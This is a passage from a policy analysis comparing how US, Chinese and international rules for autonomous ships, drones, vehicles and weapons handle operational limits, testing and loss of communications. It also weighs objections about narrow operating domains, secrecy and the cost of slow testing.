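| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous US weapons | Issued January 2023, binding within the department |
| IMO code | Cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more | Voluntary since July 2026 |
| Part 108 | US drones flown beyond the operator's sight | Final version not issued by 3 December |
| China's safety standard | Automated driving systems | Approval draft, completed June 2026 |
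| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Voluntary, third edition 2023 |
| ISO 34503 | ODDs of automated road vehicles | Voluntary, published 2023 |

The directive may change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the directive's definitions should be updated because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

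The directive excludes unarmed platforms and the IMO code covers only large cargo ships, so an unarmed 24-foot navy boat falls under neither. Other naval test requirements may still apply to it.

#### Limits and testing

Of these documents, the IMO code and ISO 34503 come closest to requiring an ODD in measurable terms, but both leave others to set the values. The directive instead limits the weapon's behavior. A weapon must complete its attack within a time frame, an area and other constraints, including environmental ones, that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Scharre (2023) notes that the directive's 2012 edition set only a time limit.

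The Part 108 proposal of August 2025 would allow flights up to 400 feet above the ground by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). Those limits restrict the damage a drone can do but don't indicate how well it copes with smoke. More broadly, the FAA describes the proposed regulations as "performance-based" in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), which generally means that the regulator sets the result and industry chooses how to achieve it.

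The proposal would also make some crewed aircraft partly responsible for avoiding collisions. Under certain circumstances, those that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. These aircraft are the hardest for a drone to detect, but a small drone is also very hard for a pilot to see. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the content of the final version was not public when the FAA submitted it in July, so nobody outside government could say what it had decided about right of way.

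The directive goes furthest on realistic testing in one respect, by requiring tests against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, which a cargo ship seldom needs. Testing and other measures have to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. Scharre points out that the 2012 edition said "ensure" and considers the new wording softer. It is softer, but also more accurate, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. However, the directive doesn't quantify "sufficient". It requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself.

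The IMO code doesn't set how many trials a ship needs or in what sea states. The ship should be as safe as a conventional one, but the owner and the registering country agree on how to judge that, so a lax authority could accept six trials in heavy seas where a thorough one could ask for 59.

#### Lost communications

The IMO code has the most detailed provisions on links between ship and shore. Under the code, the link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and if capacity does fall, important data should take priority. The operator should monitor the link against stated requirements, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. Engines and electrical systems should also tolerate a lost connection, and the anchor should work remotely or automatically during a fallback.

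Elsewhere the code relies heavily on people. Operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. A remote operator can't take over while the link is down, and the six-second emergency on Watchkeeper WK050 shows how badly a takeover can go even when the link works.

China's draft standard addresses the question more directly by requiring the vehicle to respond reasonably with its own systems, without relying on a remote helper, if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. The Wuhan outage illustrates the need for this rule. How much safety it adds will depend on what counts as reasonable, since a generous reading might allow the vehicle to stop in a traffic lane.

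The US Department of Defense directive has become less explicit about lost communications. The 2012 edition had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its communications failed, it was not to choose new targets by itself. The 2023 edition drops that sentence, but Human Rights Watch (2023) observes that it still lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure.

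The definitions in the new edition give some of the same protection as the old rule. A weapon that picked its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous in that mode, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials both before development and before use. This protection is weaker because officials can approve such a weapon. The general requirement to break off an attack or seek an operator's input also remains. A weapon that has lost its link can only break off the attack, and the directive would be clearer if it stated this.

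### Objections to stated limits

A developer can set the ODD to suit the product. A boat whose ODD allows only clear days and waves under 30 cm may have a perfect safety record and be nearly useless. The developer can also blame an accident on conditions outside the ODD. The Navy's figure of one intervention every 12 days seems to have left out failures in bad weather, which would make the record look better than it was.

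Publishing how often conditions where the vehicle will work fall within its operational design domain (ODD) helps buyers judge whether the ODD is too narrow. If a boat has five independent limits and the weather and link satisfy each of them 90% of the time, the boat can operate only 59% of the time. Bad conditions don't excuse a system that crosses the edge of its ODD without detecting it, if it was supposed to detect that edge. Independent approval also helps, although some countries that compete to register ships may not be strict.

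Users may also ignore the limits, especially when a job is urgent or the seller's advertising promises more than the manual. The vehicle can enforce some limits itself, for example with a runtime monitor that slows it down or prevents it from setting off, but this works only as well as its sensors do. Users may then want an override, like the one the crew of Watchkeeper WK006 used to stop automatic aborts. Someone with the authority should be able to exceed a limit knowingly, and the vehicle should record it, because an emergency team may have good reason to risk a robot instead of a person.

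Military forces have a stronger reason to keep their systems' limits secret. An enemy who knows that a boat turns for home after 20 seconds without a signal can force it to turn back by jamming the signal. Some studies of naval autonomy are only partly public. The National Academies' *Enhancing Operational Effectiveness of U.S. Naval Forces in Highly Degraded Environments* (2022), for example, is available as an "Abbreviated Version of Full Report".

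Crews, commanders and independent testers can be told a system's full limits under the usual security rules while those limits are kept secret from an enemy. The public could still learn whether the system has been tested in heavy seas and who judged the results. Some limits are hardly secret, since any enemy knows that smoke blocks a camera. Lost-link behaviour in shared waters is more difficult, because fishing crews need to know what a drone ship that has lost communications will do next, and an enemy can find out whatever they know. A navy could use a simple public procedure in peacetime and a secret one in war, but its operators would then have another mode to remember.

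The last objection is that slow testing also harms people. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important because US forces may have to fight without reliable communications. Delays also affect civilian drone use. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that most commercial drone pilots in the United States need an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond their line of sight, which is a serious restriction after a disaster that stretches for dozens of miles.

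These costs are a good reason to avoid tests that reveal little about a vehicle's limits. A team learns more about a boat's limits from thirty trials in heavy seas than from another 300 in calm water. Developers can also release a vehicle in stages, so that it starts work early on the tasks for which they already have evidence. A drone that has passed its tests in clear daylight could inspect flood damage by day while its makers continue testing it in smoke and darkness.

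The US directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't extend to the directive's separate section on testing, so the tests remain compulsory, but the weapon can go into use without a senior official confirming that they took place.
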